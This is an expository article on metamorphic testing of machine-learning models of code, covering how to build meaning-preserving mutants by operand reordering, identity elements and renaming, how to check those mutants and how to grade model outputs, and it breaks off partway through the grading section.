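# Testing machine-learning models with meaning-preserving changes: reordering, identity elements and renaming

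## What the method tests and the ideas behind it

Metamorphic testing checks a system without a list of correct answers. The tester runs the system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For machine-learning models that read code, mathematics or logic, the tester usually rewrites an input without changing its meaning and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

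The example is a small function in the programming language Java that takes two whole numbers, a price and a tax, and returns their sum.

```java
int total(int price, int tax) { return price + tax; }
```

The next three functions are mutants of it, copies that are written differently but have the same meaning. The first swaps the operands (the two things it adds), the second adds a zero, and the third renames the variable `price` to `v0`.

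```java
int total(int price, int tax) { return tax + price; }
int total(int price, int tax) { return price + tax + 0; }
int total(int v0, int tax)    { return v0 + tax; }
```

All four functions return 7 for the inputs 3 and 4, and they agree on every other pair of whole numbers. A consistent model that predicts 7 for the original therefore has to predict 7 for each mutant, and if it reports no bug in the original, it has to report none in the mutants. When the task is to write a comment, a model may reasonably mention `v0` for the third mutant where it mentioned `price` before, so the tester has to decide for each task what counts as the same answer.

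### Form and meaning

Syntax is the written form of a program or formula and the rules for writing it correctly. Semantics is the meaning of the program or formula, which for a program is what it does when it runs. The expressions `price + tax` and `tax + price` differ in syntax but have the same semantics.

Software that processes code usually turns the text into a syntax tree first. This is a diagram in which each operation sits above the parts it works on. Here are the trees for the original sum (left) and for the mutant with the zero (right):

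```
      +                  +
     / \                / \
 price  tax            +   0
                      / \
                  price  tax
```

Swapping the operands of an addition exchanges the two branches under the plus sign in the expression's syntax tree. Adding zero puts a new plus sign at the top of the tree. Renaming changes the labels at the ends of the branches but not the tree's shape, as Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*. Because the three mutations change the tree in different ways, a model may handle one correctly and fail on another.

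Each mutation relies on a simple rule. An operation is commutative if the order of its operands makes no difference. For example, 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, but 3 − 5 and 5 − 3 differ. Multiplication and the logical "and", written `&&` in Java, are also commutative. An identity element is a value that leaves any other value unchanged when an operation combines them. It is 0 for addition, 1 for multiplication and *true* for "and", since "it is raining and true" holds exactly when it is raining. A variable's name is only a label, so the program runs the same under another name as long as every reference to that variable changes with it. Logicians call this alpha-renaming. All three rules have conditions. In Java, for instance, `+` also joins pieces of text, and there the order matters.

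A model may break these rules because names and word order are part of the written examples it learns from. Rabin and colleagues give an example with code2vec, a neural network that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. It correctly predicts `compareTo` for a method that compares two identifiers. When the researchers rename one variable from `other` to `var0`, which doesn't change what the method does, the prediction becomes `getCount`.

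### Testing without the right answer

An ordinary software test needs an expected result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Often no such procedure exists, or it is impractical to use, which testers call the oracle problem. The clearest examples are what Elaine Weyuker named "non-testable programs", which people write because they do not know the answer. One old remedy is to have a second team write the same program independently and compare the two programs' outputs. Metamorphic testing needs only one program, whose outputs it checks against a known fact about the problem.

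*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard illustration, a program that computes sines. The program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), and few people could say whether that is right. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12 (about −8.858) and compare the results. The input 12 is the source case and π − 12 is the follow-up case. The input relation is subtracting the source input from π, and the output relation is equality, allowing for rounding.

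Suppose the program has a bug that drops the minus sign from negative inputs. The program still gets sin(12) right, but for the follow-up case it computes the sine of +8.858 and returns about +0.5366. The outputs differ in sign, which violates the relation, so the tester finds the bug without looking up any sine values. Suppose instead that a different bug doubles every result. The program then returns about −1.073 both times, so the relation holds even though both outputs are wrong.

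The general form is: if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. For two inputs and a function f,

R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Here f is the function that the system should compute. The tester works out by reasoning that f obeys the rule, then runs the system to check whether it obeys the rule too. For the mutants of `total`, R is "x₂ is x₁ with its operands swapped" (or with a zero added, or with a variable renamed) and S is "the answers are the same".

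Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation more broadly, as any necessary property of f that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. S can be a relation other than equality, such as a subset relation. For example, if a database search returns records that meet any of several conditions, deleting one condition must return a subset of the earlier results. Some relations also don't split cleanly into R and S. If a program finds the shortest route from a to b, and c is a stop on that route, the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b. The tester cannot write those follow-up cases before seeing the first output, because c comes from that output. A property of a single input, such as the fact that a sine always lies between −1 and 1, is not a metamorphic relation, although a program that violates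 it is faulty.

Language models have made the oracle problem worse, because a request for a summary or a piece of code has many acceptable answers, and an exact match with a stored answer is a poor test. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine the two and found that publications accelerated after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, most sharply after 2024. In one of their examples, a model labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. This relation is sensible, but "excellent" is stronger praise than "good", so the two sentences ought to score differently on a finer scale. Swapping the operands of a whole-number sum produces two versions that are equal by a rule of arithmetic, which makes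 a failure much easier to interpret.

### What a violation proves

Rabin and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a test into five kinds, according to whether the model was right before and after the change. A tester who lacks the right answer can tell only two groups apart:

| Output for the source case | Output for the mutant | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | agreement |
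| wrong | the same wrong answer | agreement |
| right | wrong | violation |
| wrong | right | violation |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | violation |

If the mutant keeps the meaning and the question has only one right answer, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, as in every row that ends in a violation, but not which one. Agreement proves less, because a model can be consistent and still wrong, as in the second row. For example, a model that misreads `total` as a subtraction could predict −1 for all four versions. Agreement on the tested inputs also doesn't show that the model will be consistent on others.

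The tester often has the right answer for the source case because the test data came with labels. Chen and colleagues stress that metamorphic testing is still worth doing then, because it can generate new tests whether or not an oracle exists. When a rewrite keeps the meaning, the known answer also applies to the mutant, so one labelled example yields many and all five rows can be told apart.

The safer reading of a violation is that a model's correctness depends on how its input is written, not that the model lacks "understanding". In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) asked two open code models to write assertions for fragments of hardware designs. An assertion is a formal statement of what the circuit must do under a given condition. The mutations included turning `a && b && c` into `c && b && a` and replacing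 names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, and the condition in each assertion had to remain logically equivalent to the correct one. Some correct assertions became wrong, which shows that the models' correctness depended on how the design was written. Aditi explicitly declines to infer that a model "does not understand" the design, but this dependence is already a serious defect in a tool for checking hardware.

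### The other kind of mutant

Since the 1970s, software engineers have used the word "mutant" for nearly the opposite of a meaning-preserving variant. In classical mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, a tool makes small changes to a program that should alter its behaviour, and the programmer checks whether the existing tests detect them. For example, a program might set c to 1 if `a && b` holds and to 0 otherwise, and the tool replaces `&&` with `||`. When a is true and b is false, c should be 0 but is now 1. A test of that case fails, and testers say that it has killed the mutant. A mutant that survives every test points to a gap in the test suite.

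Classical mutation testing evaluates the tests, which should detect a difference between the mutant and the original, whereas the method described here evaluates the model, whose output should stay the same. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. In classical mutation testing, these "equivalent mutants" take a lot of work to weed out, and no test can detect them. Metamorphic testing with rewrites can use only equivalent mutants.

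Researchers do combine the two techniques. To find out how good a set of metamorphic relations is, they plant faults in a working program and count how many the relations expose. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations was enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. Those were conventional programs, so the figure is not direct evidence about neural networks. Diversity probably matters there too, so several different kinds of mutation should expose more than many mutants of one kind.

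### From numerical programs to models of code

Checking a program against mathematical identities is an older practice than the term "metamorphic testing". Segura and colleagues trace it to earlier work on numerical software and fault tolerance. The name and the general idea come from *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). They began by objecting that a test that finds no error usually gets no further attention, because they thought it still held useful information and could be used to build the next test.

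One example is a faulty binary search, a routine that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the routine correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. Its neighbours, 18 and 40, must therefore be in fifth and seventh place, and the next tests search for them. The routine finds neither, because it skips one element too many each time it moves to the right-hand half.

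The method also used reordering from the start. Swapping two equations in a linear system cannot change its solution, and the 1998 report uses this fact to test a program that solves such systems. Identity elements were introduced later for much the same purpose. Researchers added a connection of weight zero to a gene network and exposed a real fault in the program that analysed it.

Compiler testing extended the method to rewriting whole programs. A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, so if two source programs behave the same on a given input, their compiled versions must too. A team led by Vu Le created such pairs by deleting statements that a program never reached on the chosen input, and found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. A compiler is a conventional program and should pass such a test every time, but a neural network that reads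 code takes the same kind of input with no comparable guarantee.

Researchers began to apply the idea to such networks around 2019. In *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019) gave code2vec two equivalent versions of a method that checks whether a number is prime, one with a `for` loop and the other with a `while` loop. The model predicted the name `isPrime` for the first and `skip` for the second, for which `isPrime` was not among its top five suggestions. The paper was a short report on work in progress, with a handful of examples. In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) applied seven kinds of change to about 2.1 million Java programs and obtained some 4.1 million transformed ones.

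By 2025 there was enough material for a systematic review. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, examined 45 studies from between 2019 and September 2024 and counted 121 distinct transformations. Finding the studies was awkward, because many describe the same procedure as an adversarial attack, a counterfactual example or obfuscation. The most common categories are these (most studies use several, so the shares add up to more than 100%):

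| Category | Example | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `int a` → `int var1` | 86.5% |
| Dead code (code that never runs) | insert `if (false) {...}` | 64.5% |
| Control flow | `for` loop → `while` loop | 58% |
| Data | `8` → `2 * 4` | 50% |
| Trivial changes | `a + b` → `b + a` | 36% |
| Functions | `c = a + b` → `c = add(a, b)` | 24.5% |

The figures are approximate (the review gives both 50% and 45.5% for the data category), but the imbalance is clear. Asgari and colleagues suggest that renaming and dead code are popular because they give the tester the most freedom to mislead a model, for instance by using names that belong to a different kind of program.

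Algebraic mutations are rarer. In its varied category of trivial changes, the review cites just two studies that turn `a + b` into `b + a` and two that add an identity element to a logical expression. It cites one study that adds zero to a number, which it classifies under data. For models of code, there is plenty of evidence on renaming, but the evidence on reordering and identity elements up to late 2024 rests on a few studies.

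## Writing mutations and checking that they preserve meaning

A violation is evidence about the model only if the mutant has the same meaning as the original. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two programs as having the same meaning if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same visible effects (such as printed text or changed files), and either both finish or both run forever. They may differ in speed and memory use.

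It is hard to ensure that a mutation preserves behavior for every possible input. Mahmud and colleagues rewrite whole Python projects to test AI agents that fix bugs, and they found the conditions for a safe rewrite harder to write than the rewrites. In a short function, a tool can find every variable and every use of it. In a large project, names come from other files, values often have no declared type, and one mutant may contain thousands of edits, so a rule that fails only in rare situations will probably fail somewhere. Their tool therefore makes an edit only where it can establish from the code that the edit is safe.

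### Reordering operands

Exchanging the two branches under an operator is safe when the operation is commutative for the values that actually occur, when evaluating one operand cannot affect the other, and when the program evaluates both operands whichever comes first. Each of these swaps breaks one of the conditions:

| Original | Swapped | Values | Original gives | Swapped version gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
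| `a + b` (text) | `b + a` | a = "tax", b = "free" | "taxfree" | "freetax" |
| `A @ B` (matrix product) | `B @ A` | A = [[1,1],[0,1]], B = [[1,0],[1,1]] | [[2,1],[1,1]] | [[1,1],[1,2]] |
| `x++ + 2 * x` (Java) | `2 * x + x++` | x = 3 | 11 | 9 |
| `i < 2 && a[i] > 0` (Java) | `a[i] > 0 && i < 2` | i = 2, a has two elements | false | a crash |
| `a and b` (Python) | `b and a` | a = 2, b = 3 | 3 | 2 |

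In the third row, `x++` returns 3 and then raises `x` to 4, a change known as a side effect, so the other operand's value depends on whether it comes before or after `x++`. The fourth row fails because Java evaluates the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true (short-circuit evaluation). Programmers rely on this to put a guard before a risky operation, and the swap puts the risky operation first. In Python, `and` returns one of its operands instead of a plain true or false, so the order can matter even when neither operand is risky.

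Decimal fractions cause a less obvious problem. Computers store most of them as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and round after every addition. Swapping two floating-point numbers is harmless. Reversing three of them can change the result, as these two trees show:

```
   0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3          0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1

          +                        +
         / \                      / \
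        +  0.3                   +  0.1
       / \                      / \
     0.1 0.2                  0.3 0.2

 0.6000000000000001               0.6
```

The left tree adds 0.1 and 0.2 first and gets 0.30000000000000004, and the error carries through to the total. The right tree adds 0.3 and 0.2 first and gets exactly 0.5. Reversing the text changes the grouping as well as the order, and regrouping is only guaranteed to preserve the result if addition is associative, which floating-point addition is not. A tool that swaps the branches under both plus signs of the left tree has to print `0.3 + (0.2 + 0.1)`, with parentheses, and that still gives 0.6000000000000001.

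Sums of whole numbers in Java can be regrouped freely, because a sum that gets too large wraps round predictably to the negative end of the range. In C, however, `-1 + 1 + m` is fine when `m` is the largest possible integer, but `m + 1 + -1` overflows at the first addition, and the language doesn't define what happens next.

A comparison isn't commutative, but a tool can swap its sides if it also reverses the operator, so that `a < b` becomes `b > a`. Negating the operator instead would give `b >= a`, which is true when both values are 3, although `a < b` is false. Mahmud and colleagues restrict this rewrite to comparisons with exactly two operands, which excludes Python chains such as `0 < x < 10`, where `x` takes part in two comparisons. Because the operator changes too, a model may fail on such a mutant for reasons unrelated to order. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore classify the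 rewrite as a replacement in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, which catalogues 51 rewrites for Java and C. They reserve "reordering" for edits that move existing parts without altering them.

Python code often doesn't show whether `a + b` adds numbers or joins text, so Mahmud and colleagues run a type-inference tool, which works out from the surrounding code what kind of value each operand can have. They swap the operands only if the tool infers a permitted type for both, and they never swap the operands of `and` or `or`. This excludes many legitimate mutants but avoids nearly all the traps in the table.

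Logical operators are easier to handle in the hardware conditions that Aditi tested, because reading one signal doesn't alter another. Reordering can still change the meaning if a condition mixes operators. In `a || b && c`, `&&` ("and") binds more tightly than `||` ("or"). Reversing the names but not the operators gives `c || b && a`, which is false when only `a` is true, whereas the original is true. Aditi therefore reversed only groups joined entirely by "and" or entirely by "or", which ruled out two of the 40 hardware programs in the test.

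Mathematical text has no side effects, but whether two operands can be swapped still depends on the type of object. Swapping the vectors in a cross product changes its sign, and composing two functions in the opposite order usually gives a different function.

### Adding an identity element

The tool can put the new operator above any node of the tree, not only at the top, provided that the operation returns the old value exactly, including its type. Ordinary algebra guarantees this for numbers, but programming languages use the same symbols for other things:

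| Rewrite | Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s` → `s + 0` (Java) | the text "12" | "12" | "120" |
| `c` → `c + 0` (Java) | the character 'A' | prints A | prints 65 |
| `x` → `x + 0` (Python) | `True` | `True` | `1` |
| `x` → `x + 0` (Java, Python) | −0.0 | −0.0 | 0.0 |
| `x` → `x and True` (Python) | 5 | 5 | `True` |

The third row is easy to miss because Python treats `True` and `1` as equal. A test that compares the two results with `==` passes, but a program that prints the value now prints something different.

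Floating-point numbers include a negative zero. It compares as equal to ordinary zero, but in Java dividing 1.0 by it gives minus infinity instead of plus infinity. Adding 0 turns negative zero into ordinary zero, while multiplying by 1 leaves it unchanged, so `x * 1` is the safer mutation for floating-point numbers.

Multiplying by 1 can also change what a Python program does if the value is a list. Python multiplies a list by repeating it, so `items * 1` creates a new list with the same contents. Suppose `items` is `[3]` and the program runs `copy = items`. Both names then refer to the same list, so appending 4 to `copy` changes `items` to `[3, 4]`. If a mutation replaces the assignment with `copy = items * 1`, appending 4 to `copy` leaves `items` as `[3]`.

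For operations that aren't commutative, it matters which side the tool puts the identity element on. Subtracting zero from a number leaves it unchanged (7 − 0 = 7), but subtracting the number from zero doesn't (0 − 7 = −7). It also matters where the expression appears in the program. An `if` only checks whether its condition counts as true, so `if x and True:` behaves like `if x:` even when `x` is `5`, but `return x and True` would then return `True` instead of `5`. The tool also can't add zero to the variable being assigned, since `x + 0 = 5` isn't valid code.

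Whole-number constants avoid most of these problems. The catalogue of Xu and colleagues has one rewrite that turns `5` into `(5+0)`, another that adds zero to expressions, and two that remove the added zeros. The insertions can be repeated, as in `((5+0)+0)`, so a tester can check whether a model gets worse as more zeros are added. Operand swaps can't be built up this way, because swapping the same pair twice restores the original.

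### Renaming

To rename a variable, the tool has to change every label in the tree that refers to it and no others, which means working out the variable's scope, the part of the program in which the name refers to it. The new name must not clash with anything in that scope. Here is a Python function that uses one variable of its own and one from outside:

```python
rate = 2

def charge(price):
    return price * rate
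```

Calling `charge(10)` returns 20. If a tool renames `price` to `rate`, the last line becomes `return rate * rate` and the call returns 100, because the parameter has captured a name that referred to the outer variable. Capture can also make a true formula false. "For every number x there is a number y such that y > x" is true of the whole numbers, but renaming x to y turns it into a claim that some number is greater than itself.

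Renaming a variable can also break a program if the new name belongs to a built-in function. Suppose a function computes an average as `sum(values) / len(values)`, and a tool renames `values` to `sum`. Python then tries to call the list as a function and stops with an error. The tool can avoid this by rejecting any new name that the program already uses, including built-in names.

Other failures come from uses outside the function. Python allows a caller to pass arguments by name, as in `total(price=3, tax=4)`. If `price` has been renamed to `v0` in the function's definition but not in the call, the call fails, even though the function is correct in isolation. Programs can also look up a variable by its name as text. The expression `locals()["price"]` fails after the renaming if the tool changes only variable references, because the quoted text still contains the old name.

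Mahmud and colleagues exclude these cases. Their tool doesn't rename parameters, functions, imported names, loop variables or very short names. It also skips a variable if the code calls it, passes it as an argument, reads an attribute or an element of it, or assigns to it more than once. This leaves a small set of local variables, so a model that passes this test has been tested on a much milder change than replacing every name in a program.

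Comments don't affect what a program does, so a renaming that leaves them unchanged is valid. But a comment such as "price before discount" then refers to a variable that no longer exists, and it gives the model the hint that the renaming was supposed to remove. The tester can delete comments from both versions or update them, and should report which.

### Choosing the new name

Two renamings can be equally valid and still test different things. Suppose the variable `price` gets one of these new names:

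| Style | New name | What the model loses or gains |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | `v0` | It loses the hint in the old name. |
| Random | `qzvkt` | It loses the hint and gets an unfamiliar string. |
| Natural | `cost` | It keeps the hint in other words. |
| Misleading | `errorMessage` | It gets a hint that points to the wrong thing. |

Neutral names test whether a model can work from the structure of the code alone. A failure on a plausible name such as `cost` is more worrying in practice, because a programmer might well choose it. Misleading names test whether the model relies on the name or the code when the two conflict.

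The naming styles overlap. Rabin and colleagues used names such as `var0`, choosing a number not yet used in the same scope, and noted that a GitHub search found `var0` in more than 75,000 Java classes. A model has therefore probably seen `var0` often but may never have seen `id_000`, though both names are neutral. Mahmud and colleagues look for a synonym in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, and use five random letters if they find none, so their renaming results mix natural and random names.

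Some researchers try many candidate names on the model and keep one that changes its answer. This is a much harder test than drawing one name at random, because the model fails if any of the candidates misleads it. If each candidate had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer, a search through 50 candidates would succeed about 64% of the time. Failure rates from the two methods therefore aren't comparable, even when papers call both methods "variable renaming". Asgari and colleagues complain that studies define renaming inconsistently and in varying detail, so a report should state the rule for choosing names as well as the mutation.

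### From source code to mutant

A program that generates mutants usually works in five steps:

1. Parse the original into a syntax tree.
2. Find the places where the pattern matches, and discard those where the conditions don't hold.
3. Apply one change to the tree.
4. Print the tree as text again.
5. Check the result.

Working on the tree prevents errors that are common when a tool edits the text directly. This Python program adds a zero to one factor of a product:

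```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse("net = price * count")
product = tree.body[0].value               # the node for price * count
product.left = ast.BinOp(product.left, ast.Add(), ast.Constant(0))
print(ast.unparse(tree))                   # net = (price + 0) * count
```

The printing function adds the parentheses because the tree requires them. A search-and-replace that turned `price` into `price + 0` would have changed `price * count` to `price + 0 * count`, which equals `price`. With a price of 5 and a count of 3, the result would be 5 instead of 15.

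Python's standard `ast` module discards comments and the original spacing, so the mutant differs from the original in more than the intended change. To avoid this, the tester can parse and print the original in the same way, or use a library that keeps the layout, such as LibCST, which Mahmud and colleagues use.

The second step takes most of the effort, because rewriting code that matches the pattern may still change its meaning. Xu and colleagues give the example of converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop, which moves the counter's update to the end of the loop body. If the body contains `continue`, which skips the rest of the current iteration, the `for` loop still updates the counter, but the new `while` loop doesn't. A loop meant to skip the number 1 can then stay at 1 forever. The tool has to detect the `continue` and either repeat the update before it or leave the loop unchanged.

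If each mutant contains only one change, a failure is easy to trace. Testers who want a harder test apply several changes. If each change preserves the meaning of the program it is applied to, so does the whole sequence, but in practice the changes interfere with each other. Adding zeros and then removing them leaves the program as it was, and deleting a branch removes all the places in it where later changes could have been made. Xu and colleagues run their 51 rewrites in a fixed order that begins with deletions and ends with renaming and insertions. They check the conditions again before every edit and reject any edit that would restore an earlier version of the program.

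### Checking the mutant

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Testers therefore set careful conditions on when a mutation may be applied, and combine them with checks that are each incomplete. The simplest check is to parse the mutant again or compile it, which catches broken syntax and undeclared variables but does little to verify that behaviour is unchanged.

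The most common way to check behaviour is to run both versions on the same inputs. Xu and colleagues compare the printed output, the files written and the exit code. They applied all 51 rewrites together to two collections of complete programs. All 3,212 mutants they tried to compile did compile. For 1,165 programs they could also compare runs, on 5,282 inputs in total, and they found no differences. That is an average of fewer than five inputs per program, so they could easily have missed a fault in a rarely used branch. They used only inputs on which the original finished normally, so the check cannot reveal a change in how a program fails. Their third collection consists of Java methods without the surrounding code, so they could only check that those mutants parse.

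Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 transformations with the nearly 43,000 tests that come with three large Python projects. They applied each transformation separately, at every suitable place, and every test gave the same outcome as before. This is much stronger evidence than running each program on a few inputs, but, as they point out, it is not proof, because tests cover only part of what a project does. They relied on this validation when they generated the mutants for their experiment and did not rerun the tests on each one.

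A truth table lists every combination of values for a condition built from true-or-false parts. With n parts there are 2ⁿ rows, so 16 parts give 65,536, which a computer checks in moments. Aditi used truth tables up to this size to score the models' answers, and the same method can verify a mutant. However, a truth table ignores the order of evaluation, so `i < 2 && a[i] > 0` and its swapped version have identical tables even though the swapped version can crash. An ordinary truth table also omits two values that hardware signals can have besides 0 and 1, "unknown" and "disconnected". The condition "a or not a" is true in every row of such a table, but in a SystemVerilog simulation it is unknown when `a` is unknown. Aditi excluded the kinds of program that often depend on these extra values.

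A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, can also handle numbers. To compare two expressions, the tester has the solver look for an input on which they differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the expressions agree on all inputs. The proof holds only for the solver's description of the programming language, which may be too simple. If that description treats decimal fractions as exact real numbers, the solver will prove that 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 equals 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, although the computer's results differ. Solvers can also run out of time, especially on programs with loops.

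The strongest check is a proof of equivalence that a small, trusted program verifies step by step. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) states in the proof assistant Lean that the original and rewritten functions agree on every input, tries a fixed series of proof methods, and certifies the rewrite if one succeeds. When all the methods fail, the two functions may still be equivalent, so this check discards some good mutants. It also requires the program to be written in Lean or translated into it, and the proof would not cover mistakes in the translation.

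In formal mathematics, two statements can be logically equivalent without having the same meaning. Any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, since each holds whenever the other does. "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many prime numbers", but neither is an acceptable mutant of the other. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which examines translations of mathematical statements into Lean, therefore requires the proof in each direction to use the statement it starts from. It also rejects proofs that contain gaps or rely on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that passes these checks still shows only that the two formal statements are true under the same conditions, not that they make the same claim as the original English sentence.

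### How often published mutations go wrong

Transformation code from earlier papers can change what a program does, but testers often reuse it and assume that it works. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found that most of the transformations they tried could change a program's behaviour. They wanted to improve tools that look for security flaws in C and C++ code, by letting a model judge several equivalent versions of a function and combining its answers.

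Hort and colleagues found 28 publications with 94 different transformations. Renaming variables was the most common, used in 25 of the 28 papers. Five papers added a neutral element and three swapped operands. Nineteen had released their code, and Hort and colleagues chose four of these that worked for C or C++ and offered several transformations, which gave them 39 to implement. They applied each one to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 of the results by hand. They rejected a transformation if they found even one function whose meaning had changed.

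They rejected 23 of the 39 and kept 16. One of the four papers, which describes a system called NatGen, had no transformation left.

The faults were mostly oversights. One transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter into the loop, so that `int i; for (i = 0; ...)` became `for (int i = 0; ...)`. This breaks the function if it uses `i` again later, as a second loop did in one example. A renaming tool missed variable names inside the low-level assembly code that some C functions contain. Other transformations were designed for whole files and were unsuitable for a single function, for instance because they added imports. Code from research on disguising a programmer's style sometimes needed a second file with the style to imitate.

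The 59% is the share of transformations with at least one observed fault, and the share of faulty mutants may be much smaller. These faults don't necessarily make the original papers' results wrong, because several transformations failed on kinds of code that those papers may never have used. But the check could also have missed faults. If a transformation goes wrong in one case out of 20, there is about a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen examples will all look correct. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might find further faults, and they recommend a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness.

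The 16 surviving transformations also varied in usefulness. On average, about six of them applied to each of the 2,732 functions in the test set. Four applied to every function, but these only changed spacing or comments or added dead code. Some of the others applied to just three functions.

The surviving mutants changed the models' verdicts in 49% of cases. VulBERTa, the better of the two models, was right 64.7% of the time on the original functions, but a majority vote over its verdicts on the mutants was right only about 51% of the time. Labelling every function as safe would have been more accurate, since about 54% of the functions in Devign are safe. Equivalent versions of a function can therefore reveal that a model is unstable, but taking a vote over its answers to them may not improve its accuracy.

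### Mutations written by language models

Writing transformations by hand is slow, and researchers tend to reuse the same few. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, have a language model write them instead. They consider renaming and operand swaps too weak to properly test a clone detector, a model that judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

Their system first shows Gemini 2.5 Pro five Python programs and asks for a transformation that applies to all of them and differs from those it has already suggested. Repeating this produced 20 new transformations, such as "Modular Arithmetic Distribution". The language model then writes a program to carry out each one. This costs much less than asking the model to rewrite every test case, and each program applies the same rule every time.

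For every transformation, the system generates 20 candidate programs and tries them on 1,000 Python programs that come with unit tests, which are small tests of a program's behaviour. Each candidate T gets the score

R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)).

Here n is the number of test programs and xᵢ is one of them. A is 1 if the mutant passes the unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. L ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the clone detector rates the two versions as less similar. The candidate with the highest score is selected.

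This formula gives higher scores to mutants that are both correct and confusing, but a candidate can score well without being correct on every program. A candidate that breaks half the programs and reaches a distance of 0.9 on the rest scores 0.45, which beats the 0.4 scored by one that is always correct and reaches a distance of 0.4. The system compensates for this at the next stage, where it searches for damaging combinations of transformations and discards any mutant that is invalid or fails its tests.

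Hooda and colleagues also compared generated versions of four familiar transformations with hand-written ones from an earlier study. They counted how many of 1,000 programs each version changed without breaking:

| Transformation | Hand-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables | 989 | 760 |
| Rewriting conditions | 680 | 458 |
| Exchanging `for` and `while` loops | 621 | 706 |
| Swapping `if` and `else` branches | 241 | 218 |

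They describe the numbers as roughly the same, which overstates the similarity for the first two rows. The count doesn't separate programs the tool broke from programs it left unchanged, so it isn't clear whether the generated renaming is unreliable or merely applies less often. The 20 new transformations vary even more, from 11 programs to 840.

The resulting mutants are effective. For the clone detector CodeBERT, the average distance between a program and its worst mutant rose from 0.243 with the earlier hand-written transformations to 0.947, on a scale where 1 means "not a clone". But the system selects mutants that confuse the model, and these may not look like code a programmer would write. Asgari and colleagues suggest that testers measure how natural and readable their mutants are, as well as how many compile.

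*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) applies a stricter rule to automatically generated transformations. The paper tests tools that search Rust programs for security flaws without running them. The system first tries each new transformation on a set of programs with predictable output, compiling and running the original and the mutant on the same inputs. It rejects the transformation if the behaviour differs for even one program, however much the transformation confuses the tools on the others. The check still depends on which programs are in the set. For example, a renaming tool that fails to handle assembly code would pass if none of the programs contained any.

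## Deciding what must stay the same and scoring it

In a valid mutant, the relation between the two inputs is known. The tester still has to decide what relation must hold between the model's two outputs and write a program, the grader, to check it. A faulty grader is easy to mistake for a faulty model. It may report failures that never happened because it is too strict, or miss real ones because it is too lenient.

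### The output relation for each task

| Task | What must stay the same | How the grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Classify code, e.g. "bug" or "no bug" | the label | compare the labels |
| Predict what a program returns | the value | evaluate both answers and compare the values |
| Write or complete code | the code, apart from renamed variables | map the new names back, compare the text, then run tests |
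| Write an assertion | the logical meaning | truth table, solver or model checker |
| Explain or summarize | the meaning | similarity score or human reader |

Labels are the easiest outputs to compare, but they can hide how much the underlying probabilities have changed. Suppose a bug detector gives each function a probability of containing a bug and raises an alarm above 50%. A drop from 51% to 49% changes the label, but the much larger drop from 99% to 55% doesn't. If the model provides probabilities, the tester should also report how much they change.

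When an answer gives a location in the code, the expected answer must change if the mutation shifts that location. If a model finds a bug on line 12 and the mutation inserts a line above it, the correct answer for the mutant is line 13.

For generated code, the grader first has to undo the renaming. Suppose a model completes the body of `total`, and the first parameter is named `v0` in the mutant instead of `price`. The grader changes the answer `return v0 + tax;` back to `return price + tax;` and can then compare it with the answer to the original. This works only if each new name stands for exactly one old name. It also fails if the model's answer to the mutant introduces a new variable called `price`, because two different variables then have the same name.

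Even a perfect mapping leaves some false alarms. For example, the answer `return tax + v0;` maps back to different text but computes the same sum. So when the texts differ, the grader should run both versions on tests before reporting a violation.

### False alarms from comparing text

When a Python program returns a list of two letters, a model may answer `['a', 'b']` for the original and `["a","b"]` for the mutant. These are the same list, but a text comparison reports a violation. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, avoid this by evaluating each answer as a Python expression.

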